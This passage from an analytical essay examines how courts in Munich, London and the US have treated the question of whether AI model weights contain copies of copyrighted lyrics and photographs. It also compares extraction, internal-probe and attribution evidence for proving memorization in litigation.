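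The court also rejected an idea close to the functional test. It found that a work can be a reproduction even if it is hard to perceive and recovering it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. Under that rule, the hard-to-extract parts of *The Da Vinci Code* could count as copies in Germany but not in the United States.

Finally, the court held that Germany's exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI. The exception allows a company to copy works to prepare them for analysis. It does not cover a copy that stays in the model afterwards, because that copy serves no further analysis.

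### London: Stable Diffusion

A week earlier, the English High Court had decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case against the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty had by then dropped most of its copyright claim. Tobitt (2025) reported in the trade publication *Press Gazette* that Getty withdrew its claim about training because it admitted there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, Getty also abandoned its claim about specific outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them.

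Getty's remaining claim was secondary infringement, which covers people who import or distribute infringing copies. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) explains that Getty argued importing the model's weights was illegal because making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that Getty did not argue that the model was, or contained, a copy of any of its photographs. Getty argued that the statute did not require one.

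The judge, Joanna Smith, disagreed and held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI*, a summary by another law firm, Simkins, sets out the technical findings. Training on infringing copies had altered the weights, but the weights held only learned patterns and features and never stored the visual information in Getty's photographs.

This finding is wrong as a general description of Stable Diffusion. Webster had shown that version 1 could reproduce some training images almost exactly, and a pattern specific enough to reproduce one photograph carries that photograph's visual information. But the finding may well be right about the photographs in the case. Known copies are a tiny share of the training data, and Getty was not trying to prove that its own pictures were among them.

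The two rulings therefore conflict less than their results suggest. In Munich, the defendant admitted training on the works, the court had examples of the output, and the claimant argued that the model contained copies. In London, there was no longer a claim about outputs, and the claimant did not argue that the model contained copies. The courts still seem to disagree about the law. The Munich court would treat learned patterns as a copy if they were enough to reproduce the work, while the High Court in London contrasted learned patterns with stored works.

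### Appeals and other courts

Both cases are on appeal. The summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the German case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. In England, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 because the meaning of "infringing copy" could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, written in 2026 in the week of the hearing, reports that Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal.

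The judge has already decided some of the other issues in Getty's favor. According to the US law firm Paul, Weiss, she found that offering the weights for download in the UK amounted to importing them. She also found that if the model had been an infringing copy, Stability would have known, or had reason to know, that it was.

The Munich Regional Court I has since extended its reasoning to music. In July 2026, it ordered the AI music company Suno to pay damages in another case brought by GEMA (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, *taz*, 2026). *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) describes the decision, which concerned six compositions. The court again found that the model had memorized the works and again compared it to a JPEG or MP3 file. It also found infringement in the training, in offering the model to the public and in the outputs. It applied US law to the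 training, which took place in the United States, and rejected Suno's fair use defence.

The Court of Justice of the European Union may settle some of these questions for all member states in C-250/25, a pending Hungarian case noted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot. That concerns outputs, though, and a court could hold a company responsible for an answer without deciding whether the model is a copy.

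US courts had not yet faced that question when Lemley and Cooper published their article in 2026. Judges in *Andersen v. Stability AI* and *Kadrey v. Meta* had dismissed a broader claim, that a model is an infringing derivative work simply because a company trained it on protected works. Another judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, and a fourth had ruled that training a legal research tool that competed with its source was not. Those two fair use rulings concern the copies a company makes for training, not what remains in the weights.

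Claims about output have had more success at an early stage. Judges let claims by *The New York Times* and a group of authors proceed on the basis that some of OpenAI's outputs were substantially similar to their works. But the judge in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* dismissed the claim that every output of a model trained on a book infringes the book's copyright. In February 2026, Haviv and colleagues wrote that no court had decisively ruled on infringing outputs, largely because claimants had not produced enough evidence of them.

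### Comparing the three kinds of evidence

The table compares three kinds of evidence. The error rates come mostly from small or open models, so they may not hold for commercial models.

| | Internal signatures | Extraction with matched controls | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can show | Which words or parts of a picture depend on the weights and which on the prompt | That the weights hold information about a work that general predictability does not explain | Which training examples match the output or made it more likely |
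| Access needed | Weights and activations | Outputs, and preferably token probabilities | Training data, plus the weights for influence scores |
| Known error rates | 99.9% accuracy for one text probe, on labels derived from one of the model's own neurons; 78% of memorized captions caught at 1% false alarms for one image detector | A false-positive rate chosen in advance, such as 0.1%; no known rate of misses | No certified false-positive rate; the best influence scores had a correlation of 0.39 with actual retraining |
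| What a developer could manipulate | Retrain the model to weaken the signal without removing the work | Filter outputs, withhold probabilities or retire the model | Leave documents out of the search or define copies narrowly |
| What a claimant could manipulate | Choose the layer or threshold after seeing the results | Put the work in the prompt, report only the best attempts or choose controls that are hard to predict | Count short or common matches, or present influence as proof of copying |

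The parties could prevent many of these manipulations by agreeing on the model version, prompts, controls, threshold and definition of a match before anyone sees the results. A claimant should also disclose how many works it tried. Suppose a music society tests 1,000 songs at a false-positive rate of 1% and sues over the ones the test flags. Even if the model had memorized none of them, the test would flag about ten. A second test, on passages that weren't used to select the songs, would show whether the result holds.

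Haviv and colleagues propose similar rules for copyright research. Researchers should report what prior knowledge they used, whether the similarity persists across different prompts, and whether similar output would appear without access to the original. Matched controls test the last point for text the model has never seen.

### One disputed lyric

The "Atemlos" case shows how the evidence would fit together. The court had the chatbot's answers, but the further tests described here are hypothetical.

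The model's answers support the premise that it outputs a near-exact copy of the lyric. Someone has to line the answers up with the original and mark every change. The chorus should count only once, because the model may have copied the repeats from earlier in its own answer.

The opening of the chorus is also weak evidence that the words came from the weights. Many people know the song by the chorus's full first line, "Atemlos durch die Nacht", so a prompt with that title supplies the line. The next line ends in "erwacht" ("awakes"), which a model could predict from its rhyme with "Nacht" ("night"). The verses are a better test because the title doesn't reveal most of their wording.

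To run that test, an investigator could collect 999 passages from German pop songs published after the model's training data ends, including newer songs by the same writer if possible. The investigator would prompt the model with each song's title and the lines before the passage, then measure the probability of the next 50 tokens. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest probability among the controls. Suppose that threshold is 10⁻¹⁵, and the passage from "Atemlos" has a probability of 1%, higher than any control. The passage then exceeds the threshold by a wide margin, and its p-value is 1/1,000.

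This result supports the premise that neither the prompt nor predictability explains the match. It also supports the premise that the weights encode the passage, because nothing else available to the model distinguishes this song from the controls. It is not direct evidence about the rest of the lyric, so the investigator would have to test other passages. The 1% probability also matters under the functional test, since a user would have a 95% chance of seeing the passage within about 300 attempts.

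Attribution adds less here because OpenAI admitted training on the lyric. If a developer denied doing so, a search of the training data could settle whether it had, provided the developer handed over all of the data. The search could also show where the words came from. OpenAI claimed that it had found each of the nine lyrics on at least one website that did not block the crawler collecting its data. GEMA replied that most of the sites OpenAI named had reserved their rights. If the model consistently repeated one website's transcription error, that would suggest the website was a source, which could matter to a defence based on permission.

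Internal evidence could show which words in the passage the model stored and which it worked out. An investigator could replace hidden states from the prompt, as the Stanford AI Lab did with *Harry Potter*, and see which words change. Suppose 30 of the 50 tokens depend on stored information, 12 repeat earlier lines and 8 follow from grammar or rhyme. This would explain more precisely how the model produced the verse, but it would not weaken the copyright case much. The songwriter chose all 50 tokens, and a model can still reproduce the verse by storing only the hard ones and working out the rest.

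So internal evidence would add little to a well-controlled extraction test of whether the weights encode the lyric. It would be more useful if the user had pasted part of the song into the prompt, since the investigator could then try to determine which lines the model copied from the prompt and which it reproduced from its weights. It could also help if a filter blocked the answer, or if the developer claimed to have removed the song.

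None of these tests can establish the last premise, that such an encoding is legally a copy. The Munich court could accept that the encoding existed without knowing how it worked. A court applying the functional test would ask how easily a user could get the lyric from the model, and extraction measures this more directly than an analysis of neurons does.

### Getting access to the model

GEMA could type prompts into OpenAI's public chatbot but could not inspect the model behind it. It complained in court that everything technical happened on OpenAI's side. The court issued two secrecy orders, and GEMA asked it to lift the secrecy. In the United States, a party can demand relevant material from its opponent before trial, and a judge can restrict who sees it. But a developer has strong reasons to resist handing over its model's weights, because they are its most valuable secret. Even an expert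 who gets access may be unable to publish enough for others to check the work.

Token probabilities are a possible compromise, since they reveal far less than the weights do. The Munich court noted that users of OpenAI's programming interface could request them. But an interface that gives probabilities only for the words the model generates is not enough, because scoring a disputed lyric requires the probability of every word in it, including words the model would rarely choose. A developer could run an agreed test itself and hand over the results, but the claimant would need some way to confirm that the developer had used the right model.

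The model that an expert needs to test may also become unavailable. OpenAI removed model 4 from its chatbot in Germany on 30 April 2025, five months before the hearing. GEMA had saved screenshots, which preserve an answer but not the activations that produced it or the probabilities of the alternatives. OpenAI also told the court that it keeps adjusting its models' weights after the main training. An expert who tests a later version could get a different result even if the earlier measurement was correct.

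Small numerical differences between computers can change a recitation even when the weights are the same, as Eichin and colleagues suspected had happened with Pythia. A reliable record would therefore include the weights, the exact prompt, the software, the sampling settings and the seed (the number used to generate the computer's random choices).

### What an expert would have to show

Courts differ in how they treat technical evidence. German judges weigh evidence freely and decide whether it convinces them. The Munich court compared the lyrics with the chatbot's answers and cited published research, including Cooper and Grimmelmann's article. It did not base its finding on activations, attention patterns or changes to the model's internals. In the Getty case, according to Haviv and colleagues, the High Court relied on testimony from technical experts.

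In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party that calls an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court said a judge can consider whether others can test the method and have done so, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it.

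An expert who uses extraction with matched controls can answer questions about error rates well, at least for passages drawn from a larger population. The method's certificate does not apply to the overlapping passages of a single book, so the expert would need another justification for comparing those passages with controls. In both cases, the opposing expert can dispute whether the controls are similar enough, and a judge can follow that dispute without understanding the model's internals.

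Results from internal detectors would be harder to defend. Studies disagree widely about how many memorized captions a detector can catch by measuring the gap between Stable Diffusion's noise predictions, so an expert would have to explain which figure applies to the picture in dispute. Slonski's text probe was highly accurate on Pythia 1B, but that doesn't establish its accuracy on a commercial model with a different design. An expert would need to build a new probe for that model and test it on examples whose origin is known, which again requires access to the weights and training data.

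An intervention can be more persuasive than a detector because it tests a cause. But if an expert switches off a group of neurons and the model stops producing a lyric, the court still needs to know whether the model can produce other lyrics. Chang and colleagues found that such removals can also erase related passages, so without that check, the experiment might show only that the expert had damaged the model's ability to produce lyrics.

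### Filters and removal

A developer can change the evidence during a case, as Stability did when it blocked Getty's prompts. Such a block stops particular requests without changing the model's weights. It can prevent further harm, but it also makes the original output harder to reproduce, so a claimant needs to record the tests before sending a complaint.

The Munich court made one order about the chatbot's answers and another about the models. A filter that catches every version of the nine lyrics could satisfy the first order but not the second, because the court treated the weights themselves as a reproduction. OpenAI told the court that current research offers no way to make a model unlearn specific content. If that is right, OpenAI would have to replace the models, retrain them without the lyrics or get a licence.

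Changing a model's weights does not prove that the copied images are gone. Kowalczuk and colleagues recovered most of the images that pruning had seemed to remove from Stable Diffusion. An auditor who prompted the model with only the original captions would have reported that the removal had mostly worked.

Internal evidence is therefore better suited to audits than to court cases. A developer that wants to know whether a removal worked can give an auditor the weights, the training data and a copy of the model from before the change. The auditor can then test many works, including ones that nobody has sued over, and compare the results with those for works the model never saw. A claimant in court usually has only one song and a few screenshots, while the defendant controls the rest of the evidence.
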